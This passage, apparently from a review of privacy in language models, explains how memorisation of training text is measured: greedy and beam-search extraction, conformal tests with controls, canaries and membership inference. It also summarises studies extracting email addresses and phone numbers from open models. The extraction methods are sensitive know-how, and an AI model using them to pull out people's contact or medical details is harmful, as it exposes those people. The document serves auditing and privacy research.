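
What a model already knows can also help predict which passages it will memorise during fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier to make this prediction using only measurements from the model before fine-tuning. The classifier also worked for other subjects, model families and sizes. Removing the passages it ranked as most at risk greatly reduced memorisation and had almost no effect on the model's usefulness. A clinic could use a method like this to find risky notes before training a model on them.

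The same study fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and found that the memorisation rate followed a power law, so each doubling of model size multiplied the rate by a roughly constant factor. The hospital study found no such pattern, but its models came from three families and produced so few exact names that chance could hide a trend.

Language also made a small difference. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on synthetic financial documents in seven languages and extracted names more often from the English and Spanish documents than from the German, Italian and Swedish ones, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points.

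### When a deployer publishes a fine-tuned model

The hospital researchers kept their fine-tuned weights inside the hospital's systems. Other deployers may publish theirs, perhaps so that clinics with less money can use the same tool. If the published weights encode a patient's name or telephone number, the deployer has no more control over that information than a developer has over a released model. Fine-tuned weights can encode such details even if the original developer carefully removed personal data from the pretraining text.

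Noor and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only send prompts and read the answers, and they generated at most ten random samples for each canary. Someone who downloads the fine-tuned model faces neither limit.

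## How is memorisation measured?

The simplest test of memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a passage from its training text and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. This test misses a lot of memorised text, because a model can be quite likely to produce a passage and still fail on the tester's one attempt. It can also count text as memorised when the model guessed it. Researchers have developed measures that deal with both faults. Most need the probability the model gives to each token. Anyone can compute these probabilities from open weights, but hosted services often withhold them.

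### Greedy extraction

For a greedy extraction test, a researcher usually takes 100 tokens of training text and splits them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The model receives the prefix and generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding. If s is the real suffix and y is the model's continuation, then

greedy score = 1 if y = s, and 0 otherwise

The extraction rate is the share of passages that score 1. Suffix length matters because a model may complete a short phrase correctly just because the phrase is common. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the usual minimum for claiming extraction.

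Greedy decoding produces only one continuation, so a passage the model would often generate when sampling can score 0, the same as one it would almost never generate. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in the training text of Meta's Llama 1 13B. From one 50-token prefix, greedy decoding produces a slightly altered version of Fitzgerald's text, so the passage scores 0. If the model samples instead, it produces the exact text about once in seven tries.

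### The probability of an exact match

Extraction probability, p = p(s | prefix), is the chance that the model generates the exact suffix s when given the prefix. It replaces the yes-or-no score with a probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens.

The tester can calculate the probability of the 50-token suffix without generating any text. Running the whole passage through the model once gives the probabilities for the next token at every position. The tester takes the probability of the actual token at each position in the suffix and multiplies these together. This takes about as much compute as one greedy attempt.

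The result depends on the decoding procedure. Cooper and colleagues use top-40 sampling, which keeps only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from them. If any token of the suffix falls outside the top 40, the suffix has a probability of zero.

The *Gatsby* suffix has a probability of 0.1431, which corresponds to an average of about 96% per token. The chance of generating it at least once in n independent tries is

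1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8569¹⁰, or about 79%. In seven tries it is 66%, so "once in seven" is only an average. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001. Over 50 tokens, this requires an average probability of 87% per token, so the threshold is stricter than it may sound.

Without token probabilities, a tester has to estimate p by sampling. For a passage with probability 0.01, the tester needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to estimate p well.

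### Counting near copies

Exact matching can still miss text that any reader would recognise as copied. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B had less than a 0.001 chance of generating the exact text but a 0.777 chance of generating it with different spacing around a dash.

Near-verbatim probability includes such variants. The usual measure of difference is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The near-verbatim probability is the sum over every continuation v within a chosen distance ε of the real suffix:

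p_ε = Σ p(v | prefix), for all v with distance(v, s) ≤ ε

Cooper and colleagues set ε at five tokens. In the Llama 1 13B example, the greedy continuation counts as near-verbatim and has a probability of 0.1477. The exact text has a probability of 0.1431 and a third version 0.0671, so the total near-verbatim probability is at least 0.3579. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one recognisable copy in ten tries is almost 99%.

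The true figure is higher because other variants also count, but there are too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that replace at most two tokens. Sampling also requires a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

Cooper and colleagues therefore adapted beam search. Their version works as follows:

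1. Extend the prefix by one token in each of the 40 likeliest ways, and keep the 20 most probable results.
2. Extend each of those 20 in its 40 likeliest ways, which gives 800 candidates, and again keep the 20 most probable. Repeat this until the last token.
3. At the last token, keep all 800 candidates. Discard those more than five edits from the real suffix and add up the probabilities of the rest.

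The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of all qualifying continuations. Every continuation in it qualifies and the search computes each probability exactly, but the search may drop others that qualify. For the *Gatsby* passage, the sum is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text, and the search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

Following only 20 continuations works because a memorised passage consists mostly of the tokens the model ranks as most probable. Any other token has a probability of at most 1/2, so ten of them would reduce a continuation's probability to at most (1/2)¹⁰, which is just under 0.001. A continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 must therefore use the most probable token at 41 or more of the 50 steps. A refined version of the search also discards a partial continuation as soon as it can no longer finish within five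 edits of the original text, which saves time and usually gives a higher sum.

### Results for Wikipedia, a novel and emails

OLMo 2 is a family of open-weight models with public training text, so researchers can choose passages that were certainly in it. Cooper and colleagues used the first 100 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. These are the extraction rates for the 32-billion-parameter model:

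| Measure | Exact match | Within five edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, greedy decoding with an exact match, found fewer than a quarter as many passages as the beam search. Rates for 5,000 articles from after the model's training cutoff stayed close to zero.

Model size made a much larger difference for *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers cut the novel into 13,390 overlapping passages, of which 240 were extractable from Llama 2 7B and 4,324 (32%) from Llama 2 70B. For the larger model, 1,606 of the extractable passages qualified only when near copies counted, and most of these had zero probability of being reproduced exactly.

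The emails came from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public after it collapsed. The training text of Pythia, a family of open models built for research, contains several copies of the Enron collection. Cooper and colleagues tested the first 100 tokens of each of 10,000 Enron emails on four Pythia models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. They used emails from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters as controls, after removing news digests that probably also appeared elsewhere on the web.

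The "verbatim share" of an extractable email is the probability of the exact text divided by the near-verbatim probability. This share rose sharply with model size in Pythia, so the larger models were more likely to reproduce the exact wording rather than a variant of it. For Llama 2 and *Gatsby*, the share fell with size, largely because the biggest model could reproduce many additional passages only approximately.

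How much a near copy reveals depends on the kind of personal data. A near copy of a private email reveals almost as much as the original, but a telephone number with one wrong digit does not reveal the right number. A tolerance of five edits makes no sense for a five-token email address, since five replacements can turn it into any other five-token string. Tests for contact details should require an exact match, apart from harmless differences such as spaces in a telephone number.

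### Why a match is not enough

A model can also reproduce training text that it has not memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with a deliberately flawed test. They gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B a Wikipedia passage and asked it to repeat the passage exactly. It succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training text and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from articles written after its training. The model was copying from the prompt in both cases, but the first figure alone might have been reported as a very high rate of extraction.

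The same mistake can happen in a published test that searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen text, and treats the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues tried this test on Llama 2 13B. They changed the rule for success because prompts that the original software marked as successful often failed to produce the text. They found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after Llama 2's training. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky quotation, but this method cannot establish that.

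Researchers currently disagree about whether short matches show that a model has memorised a book. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce as much as 85% to 90% of some books. They gave each model a detailed plot summary of an excerpt, generated 100 outputs from it, and counted every run of at least five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. Cooper objects that a phrase such as "two cups on the table" is too ordinary to be evidence of memorisation, and that 100 outputs per excerpt add up to about a hundred times as much text as the book, which makes chance matches more likely. The summaries may also have supplied some of the words, because although Liu and colleagues removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, a model can still rebuild a phrase from words scattered through a summary.

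Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, so the dispute is about how much of each book the models memorised. Running the same procedure on books published after the models were trained would help to settle it, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

### A test with matched controls

Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. The tester first chooses a score, such as the extraction probability, and computes it for the passage in question, known as the candidate. The tester then computes the same score for N controls, which are passages of the same kind that were certainly not in the training text. The candidate's p-value is

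p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

The tester claims memorisation only if the p-value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

With 999 controls and a chosen rate of 1%, for example, there are 1,000 passages including the candidate, so the candidate's p-value must be 10/1,000 or less. This means at most nine controls may score at least as high as the candidate, so it must score higher than the tenth-highest control.

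This limits false claims no matter how the scores are distributed. If the candidate was not in the training text and is like the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it will be in the top ten 1% of the time. Statisticians call this kind of ranking test a conformal test.

More controls allow a stricter test. With 50 controls, a 1% test is impossible because the p-value is always at least 1/51, or about 2%. With 999, a tester can set the false-positive rate as low as 1 in 1,000, which requires the candidate to rank ahead of every control.

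A tester could apply this to the earlier example of Ilse Varnholt's email address, which a model could guess with a probability of 0.78 from her firm's usual pattern. The tester would invent 999 colleagues with similar names and compute the probability the model gives each one's address. If the tenth-highest is 0.81, Ilse's 0.78 is no evidence of memorisation. Her telephone number follows no pattern, so the tester would compare it with 999 made-up numbers with the same area code. If the tenth-highest of those has a probability of one in a million and Ilse's real number has one in 2,500, the tester can claim memorisation, even though a single sample would almost never contain the number.

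The 1% applies to each candidate separately. A tester who checks 5,000 people whose details were never in the training text should expect about 50 false claims. Keeping the chance of even one false claim below 5% would require 99,999 controls under the simplest correction. The 1% is also an average over possible sets of controls. With 999 independently chosen controls, the true rate for a particular set will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

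A candidate that fails the test may still be in the weights, so a failed test does not prove that a model no longer stores information about someone.

### What can go wrong with the controls

The test depends on well-matched controls. If the controls are inherently harder to predict than the candidates, the tester will overestimate how much the model has memorised. Invented colleagues with long, unusual surnames would be poor controls for somebody called Smith, because Smith is easier to predict even without memorisation.

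Controls that contain training text cause the opposite error. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated 2024 as controls for OLMo 2, whose training text ends in December 2023, but twelve of the passages contained older text. At the strictest setting, removing those twelve raised the estimated rate of memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Some researchers argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation, because models can complete, word for word, passages that were not in their training text. Cooper and colleagues answer that the studies behind this argument did not remove near-duplicates of those passages. If a developer deletes one page that quotes the US Constitution, the model has still seen the text on many other pages. This answer is persuasive for famous texts. For less famous ones, the matched test doesn't depend on who is right, because any general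 ability to complete unseen text would raise the controls' scores as well.

### Short passages and false positives

Cooper and colleagues used the Wikipedia controls to test how much greedy extraction, the measure Meta and Google reported for Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5, exaggerates memorisation. They compared 5,000 passages from OLMo 2's training text with the 5,000 controls from 2024, giving the 32-billion-parameter model a 50-token prefix from each.

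| Length of suffix | Training passages matched exactly | False-positive rate from the controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10-token suffixes, the false-positive rate was 1.84%, about 24% of the apparent extraction rate of 7.54%. Without controls, the whole 7.54% would have counted as memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, only one control matched, and it was one of the passages that contained older text.

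Extraction probability, unlike a greedy score, allows the tester to set a threshold for each length. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95, because the model could predict so many short phrases in unseen articles. A 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. The researchers then estimated memorisation by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold:

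calibrated rate = share of training passages above the threshold − false-positive rate

This gave 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token ones. The raw match rate is instead lower for the 50-token suffixes, because long passages are harder to generate in full.

A model can be shown to have memorised even a short string. The 50-token minimum is a rule of thumb for ordinary text. A telephone number is far shorter than that, but it is much harder to guess than ten tokens of encyclopaedia prose. For contact details, controls of the same type are a better safeguard than a minimum length.

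Matched controls can also separate memorisation from a larger model's greater skill at guessing, because better guessing raises the scores for the controls too. Telling the two apart was a difficulty in the study of hospital records. Cooper and colleagues compared OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on 50-token Wikipedia suffixes. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the models' calibrated rates were 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38% respectively. At 0.1%, the rate was about 3.7% for both larger models. Larger models did memorise more Wikipedia text, but the evidence for a difference between the two largest depends on the false-positive rate chosen.

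### Memorised text that is too unlikely to sample

To measure how much of a single book a model has memorised, Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1's training text with later books by the same authors. They took overlapping passages from both books in each pair and computed the probability of each passage's 50-token suffix. They then removed quotations of older works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", from the later book and rounded its highest remaining probability up to a power of ten to set the threshold for memorisation.

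These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Book in the training text | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the first book above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

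A probability of 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage is an average of about 29% per token. The model never reached that average on the unseen novel's own prose. These thresholds come without a false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent controls. Using a later book in a different style as the control could also change the threshold. The researchers therefore also counted only text at least 100,000 times more probable than the threshold, which still made up 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

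The thresholds separate memorised text from text that is merely predictable, but they do not show what anyone could extract in practice. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of generating a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if its probability is above the threshold set by the controls and somebody could generate it with 95% probability within a realistic number of tries. They use 100,000 tries as an illustration, which requires a probability of about 0.00003 per try. By that standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word and 18.7% within five edits, compared with the 68.5% that the model has memorised.

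How much text counts as memorised depends on how it is extracted. Beam search recovered 10.4% of the novel word for word, using roughly as much computation as 20 samples per passage. This included 1.8% of the book that would probably not have appeared in 100,000 random samples. For personal data, the larger figure, which includes such text, is relevant to whether the weights contain somebody's details, while the smaller figure from random sampling is relevant to how likely those details are to get out.

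### Canaries

Uncertainty about what was in the training text, and how often, complicates all these measures. Canaries avoid this problem because the tester writes them and controls how often they appear. For example, a developer can insert a made-up name with a random six-digit code a set number of times, then check whether the trained model gives that code a higher probability than codes that were never inserted.

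Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2019, called exposure. The tester ranks all possible codes by the probability the model gives them, with the most probable first:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the inserted code)

There are a million six-digit codes. If the inserted one ranks first, its exposure is about 19.9, the highest possible. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 10, and if it ranks in the middle, the exposure is 1. Exposure is closely related to the conformal test. The rank divided by the number of codes is the p-value the inserted code would get if all the others served as controls. These controls match it perfectly because the developer picked the code at random.

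Canaries are useful for measuring what causes memorisation. A tester can vary the number of copies of a canary, as Noor and colleagues did with email addresses and telephone numbers, to find out how repetition affects memorisation. A developer can also train one model with a privacy protection and one without, then compare the exposure of the same canaries in both. The biographies inserted at random into the Hubble models' training data serve a similar purpose, and outside researchers can test for them because the models are public.

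Canaries cannot show whether a model has memorised a particular real person's details. They may also be easier or harder to memorise than real data, which appears in varied wording and among related facts. A low exposure for a random code inserted once is weak evidence of whether the model has memorised a telephone number that hundreds of web pages repeat. Only somebody who controls the training can insert canaries properly. An outsider could publish a random string on a website and look for it in later models, but would not know whether a developer had collected the page or how many copies the training text included.

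### Membership inference

Membership inference means determining whether a particular text was in the training data, even if the model cannot generate it. The conformal test is one form of membership inference, since a candidate that scores far above its controls was probably in the training text. This test compares different texts on one model, whereas the strongest older methods compare results for the same text across models.

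To apply such a method to Ilse's medical record, a tester would train many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and compute the probability that each gives to the record. The tester then checks which group the model under investigation resembles. The best-known version, the likelihood-ratio attack, fits a bell curve to each group's scores and computes

ratio = likelihood of the observed score if the record was in training / likelihood of the observed score if it was not

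A high ratio is evidence that the record was in the training data. Fitting bell curves lets the tester set very low false-positive rates with few models. With 256 reference models, a simple ranking cannot give a rate below about 0.4%, but a fitted curve's tail can give lower rates. Cooper and colleagues point out that a rate taken from that tail is only as reliable as the fit.

Reference models must also be trained on similar data and with similar methods to the model being studied. Few outsiders know enough about a large model's pretraining to imitate it, and training hundreds of such models would cost too much. Fine-tuned models are more practical targets because each reference model costs little to train. The method described earlier, which splits a fine-tuning set in half and trains a model on each half, uses the same idea with only two models.

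A low false-positive rate is essential when most of the records being tested were not in the training data. Suppose a tester checks 100,000 records, of which 100 were used in training, with a test that detects half of those 100. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test will flag about 50 records correctly and 999 wrongly, so 95% of the hits are mistakes. At 0.01%, it would flag only about ten wrongly.

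Membership in the training data can be sensitive. If a clinic publishes a model fine-tuned only on cancer patients' records, evidence that Ilse's record was among them is also evidence that she had cancer. But the tester needs the record or a near-copy to run the test, and a positive result does not mean that a stranger could get the model to output the record. A negative result is even less informative, because most training text affects the model too little to detect, as with the biographies that had a single copy in the Hubble experiment.

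### What each measure requires

| Measure | Access to the model | Knowledge of the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy extraction | Outputs, with greedy decoding | A copy of the passage |
| Extraction probability | Token probabilities, or a great many samples | A copy of the passage |
| Near-verbatim probability by beam search | Token probabilities at every step | A copy of the passage |
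| Conformal test | Whatever the chosen score requires | Similar texts that were not in training |
| Canaries | Control of training, then token probabilities | The inserted strings and their number of copies |
| Membership inference with reference models | Token probabilities | The candidate text and similar training data |

Open weights remove the main obstacle to most of these measures, because a researcher can compute exact probabilities on a private computer, without the developer's permission and without sending anyone's personal details to a company. Other researchers can repeat the test on the same weights years later, when a hosted model may have changed or disappeared. An investigator handling a complaint from someone like Ilse could compare the probability the model gives her real telephone number with the probabilities it gives made-up ones.

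The same access helps an attacker, but the attacker's task is harder. An auditor already has Ilse's real number and only has to look up its probability, while an attacker has to recognise the number among the model's outputs. The attacker can also compute probabilities, though. If the model gives one number a much higher probability than others for Ilse, but not for invented people in the same prompt, that number is a good candidate.

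Public training text helps auditors even more, because they can count the copies of a passage and confirm that their controls were absent. It also helps attackers, since searching the text for Ilse's name is easier than extracting her details from the weights. Without that text, auditors usually have to choose controls dated after the model's training cutoff, and later fine-tuning can make that date unreliable. If it does, auditors can still compute every probability exactly, but they can't be sure which texts the model has never processed.

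## How much personal data do open models reveal?

Results vary widely between published tests. In one, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters completed about 1% of the email addresses that researchers tried from its training text, and almost none when the prompt contained little of the address. In another, a model half that size completed 15%. The researchers used different texts, prompts and definitions of a leak. In a third study, models generated information about people from their names, and many of the correct answers were probably guesses.

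### Prompts that already contain most of the answer

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual open-weight models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text for all three is public, so the researchers could search it for people whose names appeared near an email address and a telephone number. They collected nearly 49,000 examples in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an address or number, used greedy decoding, and counted a success if the output contained that address or number.

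| Model size | Email addresses completed | Telephone numbers completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 billion parameters | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 364 (0.75%) | 91 (0.19%) |
| 560 million parameters | 111 (0.23%) | 17 (0.03%) |

Even these low rates may exaggerate memorisation, because the text just before an address often includes the person's name and employer. Luo and colleagues measure how much the prompt gives away with an overlap score:

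overlap = length of the longest run of characters that the detail shares with the prompt / length of the detail

The score ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation, and for telephone numbers it counts only digits. For an email address, the researchers score the part before the @ and the domain separately, leaving out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by the length of each part.

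Suppose the fictional surveyor Ilse Varnholt has the address ivarnholt@fenmark.example. The part before the @ has nine letters and the domain has seven, so the whole score is the number of matching letters divided by 16.

| What the prompt contains | Match before the @ | Match in the domain | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her full name and "Fenmark" | "varnholt", 8 letters | "fenmark", 7 letters | 15/16 = 0.94 |
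| Her full name only | "varnholt", 8 letters | "ar", 2 letters | 10/16 = 0.63 |
| Neither | 1 stray letter | 2 stray letters | 3/16 = 0.19 |

For the largest model, the average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it missed. For telephone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the successful telephone prompts contained a fax number or an extension that differed from the answer by a digit or two.

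Luo and colleagues argue that a success is good evidence of memorisation only if the overlap is low, and they call this cue-resistant memorisation. When they kept only the prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell close to zero in every language. The most likely cases of memorisation in the study are a Belarusian email address that the largest model completed with no overlap and an English telephone number that it completed with an overlap of 0.20.

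However, a limit of 0.5 is strict. It rules out the prompt with only Ilse's name, which is what most people looking for her address would start with. It would also count a memorised address as a guess if the address happened to follow a pattern.

The comparison with unseen data is more convincing. The researchers ran the same tests on 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training text, and at each level of overlap the success rates were almost the same as for the training examples. As in the conformal test, this similarity suggests that the models were guessing most of the training addresses too.

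Other tests in the study gave similar results. When the prompt contained a name but not the text around the address, the largest model produced the right email address in 172 cases, or 0.06% of attempts. Of those addresses, 143 were at Gmail, and most were closely based on the person's name. The few telephone numbers it got right all came from Russian examples in which the prompt included an email address containing the number's digits. Eight membership inference methods did little better than chance.

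The researchers also asked the models for lists of addresses and numbers without naming anyone. About 0.3% of the largest model's answers were real, which came to 140 email addresses and 2,074 telephone numbers. Luo and colleagues consider this leakage negligible, partly because many outputs were general addresses such as a company's "info@" mailbox.

All three models are small and old by current standards, and the main tests gave them only one attempt at each detail, so the results are weak evidence of how much personal data a much larger model would reveal, or how much someone could extract by sampling thousands of answers. The results are consistent with the Hubble experiment, in which models memorised biographies that appeared many times but showed almost no trace of those that appeared once.

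A model that memorises little can still expose people's personal data by guessing it correctly. Even if Ilse's page were removed from the training text, a model could still infer the firm's address pattern from her colleagues' addresses and guess hers.

### Extraction in other languages

Nazare, Profico and colleagues found much higher rates in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, published in October 2026. They tested seven open models on English web passages that contained 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 telephone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles. They gave each model the 200 tokens before each personal detail and used greedy decoding. They repeated the test with the passages translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German, and with reworded versions in each language.

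This table shows how many details three of the models completed correctly:

| Detail and model | Original English | French translation | Reworded English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email, GPT-J 6B | 726 (15.5%) | 121 | 226 |
| Email, Llama 3.2 3B | 329 (7.0%) | 195 | 78 |
| Email, Qwen2.5 7B | 328 (7.0%) | 210 | 123 |
| Telephone, GPT-J 6B | 495 (16.5%) | 18 | 50 |
| Telephone, Llama 3.2 3B | 388 (12.9%) | 111 | 34 |
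| Telephone, Qwen2.5 7B | 285 (9.5%) | 54 | 31 |

GPT-J is an older, mainly English model whose training text is public and includes these passages. Meta and Alibaba have not published the training text of Llama and Qwen, so the researchers had to presume that it contained them. Luo and colleagues had also tested GPT-J, on the Enron emails, and reported a success rate of just 0.95% for email addresses. The newer study used longer prompts, and its web passages may contain details that are easier to memorise or guess. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the text and prompts used to measure it.

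The success rates of the Llama and Qwen models fell less than GPT-J's when the passages were translated, probably because the Llama and Qwen models had more training in other languages. The researchers searched the web for 200 of the translated passages for each type of detail and found no exact copies, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the translations. A model that learned an address from an English page can reveal it in a French conversation, and an audit that uses only English would miss some of these leaks.

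Nazare and colleagues say that Twitter handles leaked at far higher rates than email addresses, and that telephone numbers leaked at the lowest rates. This order reflects the number of examples of each type. When the prompt was in the original English, most of the models completed a larger share of the telephone numbers than of the Twitter handles or email addresses.

The study doesn't measure how much of each answer could be inferred from the prompt, so some successes may be guesses. But the rewording test is evidence against guessing as the main explanation. The researchers had a model reword the passages but told it to keep names, addresses, dates and links unchanged. If GPT-J had inferred the email addresses from those names, changing the other words should have made little difference, but its successes fell from 726 to 226. For telephone numbers, successes fell by about 90% for all three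 models in the table.

Rewording the prompts removed familiar phrases, but it also changed the order in which people and organisations appeared, so some prompts may no longer have led naturally to an address or number. This can greatly affect the scores. Qwen2.5 7B produced a telephone number in only 468 of 3,000 German continuations, compared with 2,443 in French, so its low German score probably reflects a failure to produce numbers more than a loss of memorised data. The study also has no controls from outside the training text.

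### What models associate with a name

Models may generate claims about ordinary people's age, job or health. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built an audit tool called LMP2 to test for such claims. They first tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented ones, with 50 attributes for each person. Three of the models were small open ones (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B), and the other five were hosted.

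The method has a model complete a short sentence about a named person that ends partway through a word. To test whether the model can tell where Ilse lives, for example, the researchers would run the sentence once ending with the first two letters of the correct place and twenty times ending with random pairs of letters. They repeat this with up to five wordings and score each answer by combining how often the model gives it with the probability the model assigns to it. They also run the same sentences about "this person" and subtract the result, to reduce the effect of answers the model would give for anybody.

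The models were generally much more consistent about famous people than about invented ones. For famous people, the open models had an average F1 score of 0.22, compared with 0.48 for the larger hosted models. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true facts that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The gap was especially large for some family details. When asked for the names of famous people's mothers, the hosted Grok-3 had a precision of 0.71 and the open Ministral 8B had 0.02. Consistent answers were not always right. For example, many models kept giving "+1", the international dialling code for the United States and Canada, as a telephone number.

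Staufer and Morehouse then let 303 residents of 19 EU countries use LMP2 to test their own names. Each chose three attributes and entered the true answers. For cost reasons this part of the study used only GPT-4o, a hosted model. Its first answer was correct 45% of the time, but accuracy varied greatly between attributes:

| Attribute | People who chose it | First answer correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
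| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Telephone number | 4 | 0% |

For famous people, by contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83. The models could not have reached that precision by guessing, so they must have learned many of those dates from their training text.

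For ordinary people, most of a model's accurate answers are about attributes it can guess from a name or from what is common in the population. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their background, and 28% for those who did not. Having a rare name made little difference. GPT-4o was also right more often about details that participants had seen or put online (61% against 32%), which could be a sign of memorisation. But many of the easiest attributes to guess, such as sex, were also ones that people had put online. Occupation is a better test because it is harder to guess from a name. Of the participants who chose it, 83% said the information was online, but GPT-4o got only 7% right.

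Staufer and Morehouse point out that GPT-4o also did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes, which is hard to explain if it gave everybody the most common answer. However, the tool may have helped the model, because its random fragments always contained at least one vowel and so could never be "bl", "br" or "gr". If a participant entered "blue", the only such fragment was the "bl" from the true answer. Subtracting the results for "this person" should reduce this advantage but may not remove it. In a separate check on famous people, the share of facts counted as memorised stayed at 53% to 54% with anywhere from zero to fifty random fragments, so the random fragments seem to have been weak alternatives to the true ones.

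The study therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4o had memorised facts about ordinary people, and it didn't test any open models on such people. Small open models have probably memorised less about them, judging by their results for famous people. They could still make many of the same guesses from names, and open weights wouldn't prevent a larger model from matching GPT-4o.

Participants considered only 4% of the answers a violation of their privacy, and their most common reaction was "neutral". But 72% said they would want popular models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. Some explained that the data belonged to them, and others worried about misuse or mistakes.

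The low rate of perceived violations partly reflects what people chose to test. The same researchers had earlier surveyed 155 EU residents, who were most concerned about telephone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions. Fewer than 3% of the people who used the tool chose a telephone number or a medical condition, while more than a third chose sex or gender. The participants were also mostly young and male, and people who worry a lot about privacy may be less willing to enter their details into a research tool.

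### What developers' own checks miss

Developers have the training text, so they can run extraction tests that outsiders cannot. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which Google sampled passages evenly across the training text, gave the models 50 tokens from each, and checked whether they produced the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. Gemma 3 memorised less by this measure than earlier Gemma models. Google also searched the memorised outputs with software that detects personal information and found none.

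This is useful evidence that Gemma 3 seldom repeats long passages of ordinary training text. It is much weaker evidence about contact details, because the ones most at risk appear many times in the training data, and a random sample may still contain none of them. Suppose a telephone number appears on 2,400 of the 10 billion pages in a training set. A random sample of a million pages has about a 21% chance of including any of those pages.

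The test can also miss short pieces of personal data because it compares 50 tokens at a time. A model could reproduce a five-token email address correctly and then continue with different text. Too few tokens would match for the test to count this as memorisation, so the software would never check that output for personal information.

According to Kili Technology, a company that works on training data, Google's July 2026 report on Gemma 4 says that Google removed examples containing "certain personal information" from the instruction-tuning data. This should make the chat versions less likely to learn personal details during instruction tuning. But it doesn't remove anything from the earlier, much larger training set, and Google DeepMind also released the pre-trained versions of Gemma 4, which have had no instruction tuning. The description of the filter also doesn't show how much personal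 data is left in the weights, so Google or someone else would have to test the finished model to find out.

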